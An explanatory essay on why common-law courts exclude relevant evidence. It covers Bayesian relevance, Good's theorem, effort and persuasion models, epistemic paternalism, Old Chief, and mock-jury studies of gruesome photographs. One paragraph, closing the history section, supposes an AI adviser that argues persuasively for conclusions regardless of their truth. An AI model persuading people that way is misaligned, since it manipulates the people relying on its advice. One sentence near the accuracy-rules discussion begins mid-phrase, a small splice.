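# Exclusionary rules of evidence as precedents for deliberately not hearing probative information

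## What does it mean for a court to refuse relevant evidence?

Exclusionary rules of evidence keep relevant information from the people who decide the facts of a case. Courts in English-speaking countries have many more of these rules than courts in continental Europe. Under them, an American jury may have to decide whether a man committed a burglary without learning that he has committed burglaries before, or that the police found the stolen goods in his garage, even though the judge and the lawyers know this.

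Refusing relevant evidence looks perverse at first, because most people who want to find out what happened collect everything that bears on the question and then think it over. Many of the rules exist to help courts find the truth, yet they work by withholding relevant information from the people looking for it, a difficulty that Dufraimont (2008) calls "the evidence law puzzle" in *Evidence Law and the Jury*. In United States federal courts, most of these rules are in a single code, in force since 1975. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) contains the text as amended to December 2024.

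### Who decides what

In an invented case, someone broke the kitchen window of a house one night, cut a hand on the glass, and left with a necklace and some silver. Prosecutors have charged a man named Cole, who says he was at home asleep.

At Cole's trial, the jury, a panel of ordinary people chosen more or less at random, is the fact-finder, which means it decides what happened and returns a verdict. The judge explains the law and decides what evidence the jury may hear. Evidence the jury may hear is called admissible. The jury then decides how much that evidence counts, which lawyers call its weight. A judge who privately thinks a piece of evidence is worthless must still admit it if a reasonable jury could think otherwise and no other rule bars it.

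A ruling on admissibility usually begins with an objection. Under Rule 103 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a lawyer who wants to challenge the admission of evidence on appeal must have objected in time and given a specific ground. A lawyer whose evidence is excluded must make sure the judge knows what it would have been, so that a higher court can review the decision. The judge can rule before or during the trial. Under Rule 104, the judge is not bound by the rules of evidence when deciding, except for those on privilege, which protect confidences such as those between lawyer and client. The judge can therefore read a disputed document to decide whether it is admissible, even if it turns out not to be. The jury must not hear the discussion if it concerns a confession, if the accused testifies and asks for the jury to be absent, or if justice requires it. Rule 103 also requires the judge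 to run the trial, as far as practicable, so that nobody suggests inadmissible evidence to the jury "by any means".

All this depends on having one body to screen the evidence and another to find the facts. Mirjan Damaška, a Yale scholar trained in continental law, made this point central to his 1997 book *Evidence Law Adrift*. Park (1998) summarises his argument in *An Outsider's View of Common Law Evidence*. If the same people did both jobs, they would have to exclude evidence on the ground that they themselves might be prejudiced by it, and they would still remember what they had excluded. A divided court avoids this awkwardness. The division also addresses a second problem, which is that juries give no reasons, so nobody can check afterwards how they used a particular item. Continental courts justify their verdicts in writing, but common law courts cannot get written reasons from a jury,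 so they control what evidence it hears instead.

Jury trials make up less than 1 per cent of criminal cases in Canada, according to figures Dufraimont cites, and most of the rest end in guilty pleas. But when lawyers bargain over pleas, they consider what a jury would do, which depends partly on the evidence it would hear.

### What counts as relevant

The legal test of relevance is easy to meet. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and the fact matters to the outcome. Minnesota's rule uses the same terms, and under its official comment, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, even a slight tendency is enough.

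The test has a natural translation into probability, which Lempert (1977), in *Modeling Relevance*, worked out from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new information. Write E for the new evidence. An ideally rational juror would revise the odds of guilt like this:

odds of guilt after E = odds of guilt before E × P(E | guilty) / P(E | not guilty)

The likelihood ratio is P(E | guilty) / P(E | not guilty), the probability that the evidence would turn up if the defendant were guilty divided by the probability that it would turn up if he were not. It measures probative value, which is how much the evidence should change the probability of a fact that matters.

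Lempert's own example fits the broken window. Suppose the jurors put the odds of Cole's guilt at 1:1. They then learn that the blood on the glass and Cole's blood are both type A, and that half of all the possible suspects have type A blood. The blood on the glass was certain to be type A if Cole is the burglar, and had a one-half chance of being type A if somebody else is. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.5, or 2, so the odds move from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of about 67 per cent.

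Now suppose the prosecutor offers to prove that Cole votes for a party that only one in ten of his neighbours supports. If burglars are no more likely than anyone else to vote that way, the probability that Cole does is one in ten whether or not he committed the burglary. The ratio is 1, so the odds don't change. The evidence is therefore irrelevant, which is enough to make it inadmissible, even though some jurors might dislike Cole for his vote.

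Lempert offers the formula as a way of thinking about the rules, not as a calculation for jurors to perform. Scholars have long disputed whether it captures what lawyers mean by probative value, and ten evidence scholars debated the question at length in an exchange that Park, Tillers and colleagues (2010) published as *Bayes Wars Redivivus*. Risinger (2010) objects in *Inquiry, Relevance, Rules of Exclusion, and Evidentiary Reform* that relevance depends on who is processing the information as well as on the information. He borrows an example from another scholar, Craig Callen, in which a man is accused of a shooting, nobody has found a bullet, and the prosecution wants to prove that he works with extremely cold substances in a laboratory. This fact would mean nothing to most jurors, but it becomes damning once they learn that a pellet of frozen gas, fired from an air gun, could kill and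 then vanish. Risinger adds that practically everything would be relevant to everything for an all-knowing reasoner, so a test of relevance that ignores the limits of the audience excludes hardly anything.

Exclusion is therefore left to other rules, which the code treats as exceptions. Under Rule 402, relevant evidence is admissible unless the Constitution, a federal statute, the rules of evidence or another rule made by the Supreme Court provides otherwise. This default is close to what scholars call free proof, in which the fact-finder may consider nearly all relevant evidence and weigh it without fixed rules. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher, wanted the default with almost no exceptions. The code nonetheless has many, including Rule 403, which gives judges general discretion to exclude relevant evidence when its dangers greatly outweigh its usefulness.

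### Five things Cole's jury will not hear

The prosecutor in Cole's case has other evidence besides blood on a window. Each of the following five items might help persuade somebody that Cole is guilty. An American court would ordinarily refuse all of them, though there are exceptions for the first three.

1. Four years ago Cole was guilty of another burglary, and a court convicted him of it. Burglary convictions are commoner among burglars than among the public at large, so the likelihood ratio is presumably above 1.
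2. A neighbour will testify that a passer-by, whom nobody has since traced, told her he had just seen Cole climb out of the window. This is hearsay: a statement made out of court and offered to prove that what it says is true. The passer-by is the declarant, the person who made the statement.
3. The police searched Cole's garage illegally and found the necklace and the silver. Excluding evidence because of the improper way in which someone obtained it is called suppression.
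4. The prosecutor writes privately to the judge that a reliable informant has named Cole as a professional burglar. Cole's lawyer gets no copy. This is an ex parte contact, a communication with the judge about the case by one side without the other side present or informed.
5. In the closing speech the prosecutor plans to ask the jurors to imagine themselves as the victim, lying in bed and listening to the glass break downstairs.

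The list is deliberately mixed. The conviction, the neighbour's report and the stolen goods are evidence in the ordinary sense. The letter may contain good information, and the problem is how it arrived. The speech contains no information about Cole. Its likelihood ratio is 1 on Lempert's formula, since a prosecutor could make the same speech against an innocent man, but nobody would make it if it had no effect.

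These refusals can look absurd to outsiders. The article *Presuppositions of Evidence Law* describes a system in which jurors deciding whether someone robbed a bank may not learn that he robs banks for a living. If those jurors hear something they should not use, they are told to disregard it and are legally presumed to do so.

### Two reasons for not listening

The reasons for refusing the conviction and the necklace have almost nothing in common. Dufraimont reports that most scholars sort the rules of evidence by purpose. Accuracy rules exclude evidence to make verdicts more accurate, while policy rules exclude it for some other end, such as deterring illegal searches or protecting confidences. Damaška calls these "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" exclusion.

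The necklace falls under a policy rule. Finding the victim's jewellery in Cole's garage is excellent evidence, and nobody thinks jurors would give it too much weight. Without it, they are more likely to reach the wrong verdict. Courts suppress it anyway because, on the usual argument, police will make fewer illegal searches if they cannot use what they find. Whether the rule is justified depends on whether police search more lawfully because of it and whether that gain is worth letting some guilty people go free, neither of which experiments on jurors can test.

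The usual defence of excluding a defendant's previous conviction is that jurors would give it too much weight. Lempert shows how large such a mistake can be with an example in which a heroin addict is charged with assault. One in 500 assailants is an addict, compared with one in 1,000 other people, so the true likelihood ratio is 2 and evidence of the addiction should double the odds of guilt. But a juror who believes that only one in 10,000 non-assailants is an addict will multiply the odds by 20. A juror who never hears of the addiction leaves the odds unchanged, in effect using a ratio of 1, which is much closer to the true ratio than 20 is.

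A rule that excludes evidence to improve accuracy therefore assumes that jurors would misjudge the evidence so badly that they would do better without it. This is a fairly demanding factual claim. If it is wrong, the rule makes verdicts less accurate and has no other purpose to justify it.

a heavy burden, and Dufraimont's reading of the research suggests that only some of the rules could carry it. She finds no support for the view that juries are incompetent in general, but good reason to think that they struggle with particular kinds of evidence. A defence of exclusion that rests on the weaknesses of jurors has to proceed rule by rule.

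Some rules serve both purposes. Courts exclude coerced confessions because they are often false and because officials should not extract them. Attorney-client privilege keeps information from the court in the case at hand, yet its defenders argue that clients who can speak freely help courts reach the truth over the long run. Both purposes also apply to the prosecutor's letter. Cole has not seen it and so cannot answer it, which is unfair to him and may mislead the judge.

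### Where the rules came from

According to the traditional account, set out in Klerman's *Was the Jury Ever Self-Informing?* (2003), medieval English jurors were local men who came to court already informed and reported the facts to the judges. Witnesses seldom testified, so there was little need for rules about testimony. Historians disagree about how well this account fits. *Passive Observers or Active Participants?* says it probably fits early civil juries better than criminal ones, and dates the change towards verdicts based on courtroom evidence to around the sixteenth century. Jurors still joined in the discussion during what the legal historian John Langbein describes as an age of "altercation" trials in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Lawyers then became involved, and Lemmings's *Criminal trial procedure in eighteenth-century England* (2005) credits Langbein's studies of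 the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, with transforming historians' understanding of how the "lawyerised" trial came about. The hearsay rule and the main rules of criminal evidence, including the one on character, developed mostly in the eighteenth century. By the nineteenth, according to Anand's *The Origins, Early History and Evolution of the English Criminal Trial Jury*, the influence of counsel had firmly established the jury as a passive audience.

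In *Law in the Backwaters*, Gross (1998) accepts that the exclusionary rules needed a certain setting to develop, with a divided court, parties who control the evidence, and a short continuous trial that leaves little time to investigate surprises. But he attributes much of their content to accident. He points out that courts admit an excited remark by an unknown member of a crowd but exclude a written report by a witness who is present and available for questioning under oath. Gross thinks the rules survive partly because almost any change would help one side and hurt the other, and partly because trial lawyers are attached to the system they know. If he is right, a rule's age is little evidence that it works.

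Over about three centuries, courts have developed answers to the question of when it is sensible to decide in advance not to hear relevant evidence. They did so with human witnesses and advocates in mind, but the same question arises when a person takes advice from an AI system that can argue persuasively for a conclusion whether or not it is true. Would it be sensible to keep some of those arguments from the person who has to decide?

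## How can a decision-maker do better by hearing less?

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an ideally rational person can't expect to make worse decisions by considering more information, as long as the information is free. Anyone who defends an exclusionary rule as an aid to accuracy has to explain why the proof doesn't apply to a jury.

### A proof in favour of listening

Good was responding to a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had posed ten years earlier about betting on a horse called Eclipse. A bettor can calculate one probability that Eclipse will win from the single fact that the champion jockey is riding, and another from that fact plus everything else he knows about the race. Ayer asked why he should prefer the second when both calculations may be correct. Good answered that acting on the second leads to better bets, or at least no worse ones. Torsell (2024),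 in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts that others had reached this answer before Good, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931.

Suppose somebody must choose an act *a* without knowing which of several hypotheses *h* is true, and that u(a, h) measures how well the act turns out if *h* is true. Before choosing, she can make an observation with possible results *e*. Good's inequality is:

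Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ Σₕ P(h | e) u(a, h) ≥ maxₐ Σₕ P(h) u(a, h)

The right-hand side of the inequality is what she can expect if she chooses now, and the left-hand side is what she can expect if she looks first and then picks the best act given what she finds. Looking first lets her pick a different act for each possible result, whereas choosing now commits her to one act for all of them. Where a result doesn't change her mind, she keeps her original choice. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare her to a government that wants to maximise national income and can either impose one tax regime on all fifty American states or give each state the regime that suits it best. The second policy can't do worse. The two sides are equal only when the same act is best whatever the result.

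Even unreliable information can be worth hearing. In Ahmed and Salow's example, a racing tip from a poor tipster is worth hearing because a rational punter has some opinion about how often the tipster is wrong and discounts the tip accordingly. By this reasoning, Cole's jury should hear about the passer-by, the old burglary conviction and anything else the lawyers want to present.

The proof needs several assumptions. Looking must require no money or time, rule out no other opportunities, and leave unchanged the facts that determine whether the act succeeds. The person must revise her probabilities by Bayes' theorem, know in advance that she will, and then choose the act with the highest expected value. The proof also concerns only what she can expect before looking, so a tip that was worth hearing can still lose her money.

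Some philosophers think that even a person like this should occasionally decline to look at evidence, and Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls Good's conclusion "clearly false". Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose single hand points to one of sixty positions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance narrows the position down to three neighbouring numbers, with the true one in the middle. She is offered two bets, one on odd and one on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins. Without looking, both are bad value. But if the hand is on 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so she bets on even and loses. The same thing happens wherever the hand points. On Ahmed and Salow's account, she can't correct for this because she doesn't know exactly which three numbers the glance has left. Other philosophers dispute that account of perception, and little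 in a courtroom resembles the clock, since the failures that matter for juries are more ordinary.

### When jurors misjudge the evidence

Suppose that 30 per cent of defendants in cases like Cole's are guilty, and that the court has a single clue, which points the right way 60 per cent of the time whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Suppose too that the fact-finder convicts whenever guilt is more likely than not. (Criminal courts demand far more than that, but the simple standard keeps the arithmetic short.)

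A sound reasoner acquits whichever way the clue points. If it points to guilt, the probability of guilt rises from 30 to 39 per cent, still less than half. If it points to innocence, the probability falls to 22 per cent. She is right 70 per cent of the time, as she would have been without the clue.

Now suppose a juror believes the clue is right 95 per cent of the time. When it points to guilt, he puts the probability of guilt at 89 per cent and convicts. When it points to innocence, he acquits. He is therefore right whenever the clue is right, which is actually 60 per cent of the time. In 1,000 trials he makes 400 mistakes, convicting 280 innocent people and acquitting 120 guilty ones. If the judge had excluded the clue, he would have acquitted everybody and made 300 mistakes, none of them a wrongful conviction.

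Good's theorem still holds by this juror's own estimates. He expects to be right 95 per cent of the time if he hears the clue and 70 per cent of the time if he doesn't, so he would ask to hear it. But his expectations are wrong, and only somebody with a better estimate of the clue's reliability can see that he would do better without it. Anyone arguing for exclusion therefore has to show both that the juror is mistaken and that somebody else can spot the mistake.

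Overvaluing a piece of evidence isn't enough to make it harmful, either. With these numbers, a juror follows the clue once he thinks it is right more than 70 per cent of the time, and from then on he is right exactly as often as the clue is. If the clue were really right 80 per cent of the time, a juror who put the figure at 95 would overrate it but still be right more often with it than without it. Exclusion helps only when the evidence is too weak to justify changing the verdict and the juror changes it anyway. A lawyer arguing for exclusion therefore has to show that the evidence is this weak, as well as that jurors will give it too much weight.

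Econlib's *From the Cutting Room Floor*, a passage left over from a 2001 article on irrational beliefs, gives an economist's explanation for why jurors make mistakes like this and don't learn to correct them. Jurors lose almost nothing by being wrong. One juror's vote may well decide the case, but the verdict doesn't affect that juror's own wealth, so nothing deters jurors from believing that handsome defendants are innocent or that DNA evidence is unreliable. On this account, hiding some evidence from jurors is a second-best remedy for a problem of incentives.

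### When listening takes effort

*Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* (Lester, Persico and Visschers, 2012) also starts from incentives, but it treats jurors as fully rational and instead drops Good's assumption that examining evidence takes no effort. In its model, jurors find evidence tiring to examine, and the accounts in a complicated fraud case tire them more than evidence of the defendant's expensive house.

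The main example concerns a car in an accident. A juror has to decide whether it was going faster than 50 miles an hour, and initially thinks every speed from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A wrong verdict reduces both the juror's payoff and society's by 100 points. Two pieces of evidence are available. The first shows whether the speed was between 0 and 20, and takes the juror 5 points of effort to follow. The second shows whether it was between 10 and 50, and takes 35 points of effort. This effort is subtracted only from the juror's payoff.

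With the easy evidence alone, the juror has a one-in-five chance of learning that the car was doing less than 20, which settles the matter. Otherwise the speed was somewhere between 20 and 100. The juror's best ruling is then that the car was going faster than 50, and this is wrong three times in eight. The overall chance of error is 4/5 × 3/8, or 30 per cent. With the hard evidence alone, the juror goes wrong only if the car was doing less than 10, a chance of 10 per cent. The four possibilities look like this:

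| Evidence the juror studies | Chance of a wrong verdict | Payoff to society | Payoff to the juror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | −50 | −50 |
| Easy only | 30% | −30 | −35 |
| Hard only | 10% | −10 | −45 |
| Both | 0% | 0 | −40 |

Society would like the juror to study both the easy and the hard evidence. The juror would rather stop after the easy evidence, because eliminating the remaining 30 per cent risk of a wrong verdict isn't worth another 35 points of effort. If the judge excludes the easy evidence, the juror can choose only between the hard evidence at −45 and nothing at −50, and so studies the hard evidence. The chance of a wrong verdict falls from 30 to 10 per cent. The juror misjudges nothing at any stage, but the exclusion leaves them 10 points worse off.

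A more capable jury may have more need of exclusion. If jurors can tell from the easy evidence only whether the car was doing less than 10, they are left in so much doubt that their best choice is to study both items, and their verdict is always right. Sharper jurors, as in the original example, can tell from the same item whether the speed was below 10, between 10 and 20, or higher. They stop early and are wrong 30 per cent of the time. If the judge excludes the item, they are still wrong 10 per cent of the time. In a more general version, the easy evidence shows whether the speed was below some chosen figure, and exclusion helps when that figure is between 15 and 40. Below 15, the item is too weak for jurors to stop there, and above 40 it is the more informative of the two.

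Exclusion can't help when every item of evidence makes the others more useful, at least if studying one doesn't make the next more tiring. The laboratory job and the pellet of frozen gas in the shooting case were like this, since neither meant much without the other. Exclusion may help when items prove the same thing. A toll record and a parking ticket may each show that a defendant's car was in New York, and a juror who has taken in one has little reason to study the other. Lester and colleagues suspect that such overlap is more common when two opposed parties gather the evidence than when a single investigating judge does, and suggest that this may be why exclusion to improve accuracy is found only in the common law. They offer no data for this suggestion, and Damaška has a competing explanation based on the divided court.

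The assumption about effort is fairly secure. Lester and colleagues cite research in which jurors who were more certain of their verdict were less likely to take in further information. The assumption about the judge is harder to believe, because the judge must know roughly how informative and how tiring each item is before anybody has studied it. Since the right decision on one item depends on all the others, Lester and colleagues conclude that judges should have wide discretion, as they do under Rule 403, instead of fixed rules. But that dependence also makes the discretion easy to misuse. A judge who kept the easy evidence from the less capable jurors would raise their error rate from zero to 10 per cent.

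### When one side chooses the evidence

Jurors seldom get to choose what to investigate. Lawyers who want to win choose for them. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) work out how much a prosecutor can gain from making this choice when the judge is perfectly rational and knows what the prosecutor is doing.

The judge in their example decides the case herself and wants to get it right, counting a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal as equally bad. The prosecutor wants convictions. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation, choosing, for instance, whom to question and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full result honestly. The judge would acquit everybody if there were no investigation, and would convict the guilty 30 per cent if the investigation were perfect.

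The prosecutor's best design lies in between. In a hundred cases, it incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A judge who sees an incriminating result therefore knows that the probability of guilt is exactly one half. She is indifferent between the two verdicts, and in the model she then convicts. (The prosecutor could remove her indifference by incriminating slightly fewer innocent people.) She convicts 60 per cent of defendants even though she knows that 70 per cent are innocent.

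She has wrongly convicted 30 people and wrongly acquitted nobody, so she is right 70 per cent of the time. If she had refused to hear the prosecutor, she would have acquitted everybody and been right just as often. This result is consistent with Good's theorem, but only just, because the prosecutor has arranged the investigation so that she gains nothing from it.

The number of errors is the same, but thirty innocent people are now in prison, where before thirty guilty people went free, and most of us think that is worse. Robertson adapts the example to a judge who minds wrongful convictions more than wrongful acquittals, and finds that the prosecutor gains even when the judge's aversion is extreme, provided that he doesn't underestimate that aversion. But he gains less, because a judge who required a 90 per cent probability of guilt, for example, would convict at most 33 defendants in a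 hundred, about three of them innocent.

All this depends on the judge's knowing how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Suppose instead that she takes every incriminating result at face value, as though the investigation were perfect. The prosecutor can then choose one that incriminates everybody, and she will convict all hundred defendants and be right 30 per cent of the time. For her, refusing to listen would be an enormous improvement. Selection by an interested party can deprive a rational listener of everything she might have learned, but it takes a credulous one to end up worse informed than she began. (A court might also refuse one-sided investigations so that prosecutors conduct fairer ones, but that is an argument about conduct before trial.)

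In a middle case, the jurors are rational but have to guess what the other side is doing. In *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, Bull and Watson (2017) imagine a defendant accused of robbing a shop at 10 p.m. He has a video of himself at a stadium 20 miles away at 9.20. At face value the video favours innocence a little, though he could have reached the shop in time by driving fast. But the jurors also know that he chose to produce it. His choice helps him if they think innocent people are more likely than guilty ones to produce such videos, but counts against him if they think only a guilty man would arrange to walk past a camera.

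Here is an invented example of how this can go wrong. Suppose such a video exists for 60 per cent of innocent defendants and 50 per cent of guilty ones. The jurors believe that, among defendants who have a video, all the innocent and half of the guilty produce it. They therefore expect to see one from 60 per cent of the innocent and 25 per cent of the guilty, and treat it as quite good evidence of innocence. In fact, all the guilty defendants who have a video produce it, while half of the innocent ones who have one hold it back for fear of looking rehearsed. Videos come from 30 per cent of the innocent and 50 per cent of the guilty, so the jurors should have treated a video as evidence of guilt.

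Each side acts sensibly on a reasonable guess about the other, and the guesses don't match. Economic models usually assume that they do, but Bull and Watson doubt it because jurors don't routinely hear cases and many litigants have little experience of court. The problem disappears when the evidence is strong, because every defendant who has it will produce it, and the choice to do so reveals nothing more. When the evidence is weak and the litigant knows much more than he can prove, its potential harm exceeds its potential benefit, and Bull and Watson would let the court exclude it. In some cases they would exclude a document by itself but admit it with a second one that makes the pair convincing. They take their results to support Rule 403 and also Rule 404, which restricts evidence of a person's character and past acts. Bull and Watson show that misleading outcomes are possible among rational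 people, but not how often they happen. A court that excludes weak evidence on this ground gives up useful information to reduce the risk of being misled.

### Protecting jurors from themselves

In 1991 the philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the name "epistemic paternalism" to the practice of controlling what other people may learn so that they will form better beliefs. Ordinary paternalism limits people's freedom for their own good, as seat belt laws do. Goldman's central examples included the American rules of evidence. Pritchard (2013), in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, quotes him as saying that the rules protect jurors "from their own 'folly'", much as parents keep dangerous toys away from their children. Goldman's test for any such practice is whether it leads people to more true beliefs and fewer false ones. That test would justify withholding the 60 per cent clue from a juror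 who thinks it is 95 per cent reliable, but not from a sound reasoner.

The comparison with parents is slightly off, as Goldman himself noticed, because jurors' better beliefs mainly benefit defendants. This makes excluding evidence easier to defend. Somebody who keeps information from an adult for that adult's own sake has to explain why better beliefs are worth the interference. Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, argues that defenders of such interference face a dilemma over whether better beliefs matter because they improve the person's life or because they are valuable as beliefs. Courts can largely avoid this dilemma because jurors exercise power over somebody else, who has every reason to want them to get the facts right. Lester and colleagues deny that their judge is a paternalist at all, since he excludes evidence to make the jurors work harder, and they compare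 him to an employer who can't observe effort.

Pritchard thinks Goldman's test is too narrow, because we may want people to have knowledge and not merely true beliefs. Ehrenberg's *Less Evidence, Better Knowledge* (2015) defends exclusion on similar grounds. He argues that how much justification a belief needs to count as knowledge varies with the setting. In everyday life we accept a great deal on other people's say-so, and he thinks second-hand statements bring these relaxed standards into the courtroom, where standards should be high and the same for every defendant. His argument is meant to hold however well jurors can weigh such statements, so experiments on jurors can neither refute nor support it.

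### Whole classes of evidence

Critics of the exclusionary rules, from Bentham onwards, have particularly disliked rules that shut out entire classes of evidence. They concede that a given witness may be worthless, but say that the court should find this out by considering the witness. Schauer (2008), in *In Defense of Rule-Based Evidence Law*, answers them with an analogy from ethics. Rule-consequentialists believe that people should follow the rules that have the best results overall, even when breaking one would do more good. Schauer argues that rules excluding a class of evidence serve similar purposes, and adds that legal rules in general work by exclusion, as when a speed limit applies even to skilful drivers.

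Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 out of every 100 items of a certain kind of evidence would do a jury more harm than good. A judge who excludes all 100 makes 20 mistakes. A judge who considers each item on its merits and gets three out of four right makes 25 mistakes and takes longer. But a judge who gets nine out of ten right makes only 10 mistakes, so that judge does better without the blanket rule.

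Schauer and Lester and colleagues therefore disagree about general rules. Lester and colleagues argue that such rules are unlikely to be the best policy because the value of excluding an item depends on the rest of the evidence in the case. That is true in their model, where the judge always makes the best choice. If judges make mistakes, a crude rule may do better than their case-by-case decisions, and which does better will depend on the kind of evidence.

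### If jurors can't weigh one item, why let them decide the case?

In 2013 George Zimmerman stood trial in Florida for killing Trayvon Martin, and much depended on which of them had attacked the other. A recording of an emergency call contained screams. One prosecution expert was ready to testify that the screams were Martin's, another that they were not Zimmerman's, and defence experts were ready to dispute this. After several days of argument, Judge Debra Nelson kept all the expert testimony about the screams from the jury because she saw no good evidence that the experts' techniques were reliable.

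Landsburg (2013), in *Judgment Calls*, thought it made no sense to keep jurors from hearing an unreliable audio expert. In Landsburg's experience, most people are either generally good or generally bad at assessing evidence. If jurors can't see through the expert, they can't be relied on to assess the dozens of other witnesses either, and we shouldn't have juries. Jurors who are fit to reach a verdict are therefore fit to hear the expert. If the worry is wasted time, the court could charge lawyers for the hours they use.

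Some of Landsburg's readers replied that the Constitution guarantees juries, so getting rid of them isn't practical, and that a billionaire could pay for enough court time to delay the verdict until he died. A better reply was that a judge can ask dispassionately whether something will sway other people too much, while jurors would have to detect their own errors as they made them. The juror who expects to be right 95 per cent of the time is in this position, because he has no way of knowing that he needs protecting.

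Another reader passed on a joke about an audio expert who had looped a short recording because he didn't have enough sound to analyse. The joke compared this to reading out the first digit of a PIN four times and claiming to have revealed the whole number. Landsburg asked why a jury couldn't have understood that. Anyone who wants to exclude evidence ought to have an answer, because if one sentence from the other side can expose the flaw, the jurors can hear both the expert and the rebuttal.

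Landsburg's argument is weak because it assumes that someone competent at one kind of judgement is competent at others. That premise rests on personal experience, and the research that Dufraimont reviewed suggests otherwise. A juror can be good at judging whether a neighbour is lying but poor at judging what a laboratory result means. Even if Landsburg were right about competence, the judge in the speeding-car example would still have had good reason to withhold the easy evidence from a juror who could have understood everything.

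## Does evidence that inflames or reveals character distort verdicts?

Psychologists have run many experiments on how jurors respond to shocking photographs of victims and to defendants' previous convictions. American judges usually admit the photographs but exclude the convictions.

### How a judge balances value against danger

Suppose Cole's burglary had ended in the householder's death, and the prosecutor wants to show the jury a colour photograph of the body. Cole's lawyer objects under Rule 403.

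The judge first estimates the photograph's probative value, which depends on what the two sides dispute. If they disagree about how the householder died, a picture of the wounds may be very useful. If they dispute only whether Cole was there, it has little value. The judge then estimates the dangers listed in the rule, which are unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury, undue delay, wasted time and needless repetition. The drafters' note to the rule defines unfair prejudice as an undue tendency to suggest a decision on an improper basis, commonly an emotional one. Evidence isn't unfairly prejudicial just because it hurts the defendant, as the blood on the glass does. Under the note, judges should also consider whether an instruction to the jury would help and whether the lawyer could prove the point in some other way.

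Finally, the judge compares the two estimates and may exclude the photograph only if the dangers "substantially" outweigh its value. If the two are about equal, or the dangers are slightly greater, the jury sees it.

The drafters had good reasons to favor admission. Evidence that jurors overrate can still improve their verdicts, so a judge who excluded everything that looked slightly more dangerous than useful would discard a lot of good evidence. The judge also has to guess how jurors will react, often before hearing the rest of the case. If the judge wrongly admits evidence, the other side can at least answer it, but nobody can make up for evidence the jury never hears. This last reason is weaker for photographs than for most evidence, because Cole's lawyer can expose a bad expert in cross-examination but has no obvious reply to a picture of a corpse.

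### Old Chief's offer

Appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's balancing under Rule 403. One exception is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Old Chief v. United States* (1997). Prosecutors charged Johnny Lynn Old Chief with assault with a dangerous weapon, using a gun in a violent crime, and possessing a gun after a felony conviction. (A felony is roughly a crime punishable by more than a year in prison.) Lempert (2001) notes that his earlier conviction would have been inadmissible if he had faced only the first two charges. The possession charge required the prosecutor to prove that conviction.

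The earlier crime was assault causing serious bodily injury. Old Chief offered to concede formally that he had a conviction of the kind the law required, so that the jurors would not learn what it was for. The prosecutor refused, claiming a right to prove the case with any relevant evidence he chose. The trial judge let the prosecutor name the crime, and the jury convicted Old Chief on every charge.

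The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision by five votes to four. Justice Souter wrote for the majority that the value of a piece of evidence under Rule 403 depends on what else would prove the same point. The prosecutor needed to show that Old Chief belonged to the legal category of people with felony convictions. The full record would have been indispensable without Old Chief's concession, but the concession proved the point completely. Naming the crime added nothing to that proof, but it told jurors who were deciding whether he had committed an assault that he had seriously hurt somebody before. The judge should therefore have weighed the small extra value of the full record against its large extra danger.

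Souter kept this exception narrow. Prosecutors can normally refuse such offers, because jurors need a coherent story to reach a verdict and may hold it against the prosecution if a bare concession replaces part of that story. A legal status acquired years earlier is outside the story, but a murder defendant usually can't keep out photographs of a stabbing by conceding that somebody stabbed the victim, because the stabbing is part of it. Justice O'Connor, dissenting, thought that an unnamed felony would puzzle jurors, and that the judge could simply tell them not to misuse the name. Her worry is reasonable, but jurors in this case were unlikely to guess anything much more damaging than the truth.

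### What photographs do to mock jurors

Photographs are easier to study than prior convictions because an experimenter can choose a case in which they prove nothing in dispute. If everyone agrees how the victim died, and the photograph gives no clue to who did it, its likelihood ratio on the question of guilt is 1, so any effect it has on the verdict is a distortion.

Kevin Douglas, David Lyon and James Ogloff published one such experiment in 1997, with 120 participants and a murder case. Some saw colour photographs of the victim, some saw them in black and white, and the rest saw none. Those who saw photographs convicted nearly twice as often as those who didn't, whether or not the pictures were in colour. They still thought they had judged the case fairly, which suggests that asking jurors whether a photograph has affected them won't reveal much.

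David Bright and Jane Goodman-Delahunty (2006) added a condition with neutral photographs. About 9 per cent of participants who saw no pictures convicted, compared with roughly 40 per cent of those who saw any. The gruesome pictures made people angrier with the defendant, and angrier people gave the prosecution's evidence more weight. But gore can't be the whole explanation, because neutral pictures raised the conviction rate about as much. Perhaps any photograph makes a prosecution case seem stronger. Gruesome verbal descriptions had no detectable effect.

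Other experiments have found no effect, and a meta-analysis by Rebecca Grady and colleagues (2018) of about two dozen studies found only a small average effect. Most participants in this research read a short summary and decide alone, so a photograph makes up far more of the evidence than it would in a week-long trial. There is probably some distortion, but the large effects from single experiments are a poor guide to its size in court.

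A judge can act sensibly without knowing how large the distortion is. Jessica Salerno (2017) found that gruesome colour photographs increased convictions by provoking disgust, but black-and-white ones did not. That conflicts with the 1997 experiment, but if a black-and-white print or a pathologist's diagram shows the wound equally well, the prosecution loses almost nothing by using it. The same reasoning applied in *Old Chief*, where the substitute was a concession rather than a different picture.

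### Two fears about character

Cole's old burglary conviction is a harder case because it has some value as evidence. Rule 404 still bars it if the prosecutor uses it to argue that Cole is the sort of person who burgles houses and therefore burgled this one. Unlike Rule 403, this ban doesn't depend on the judge's estimate in each case.

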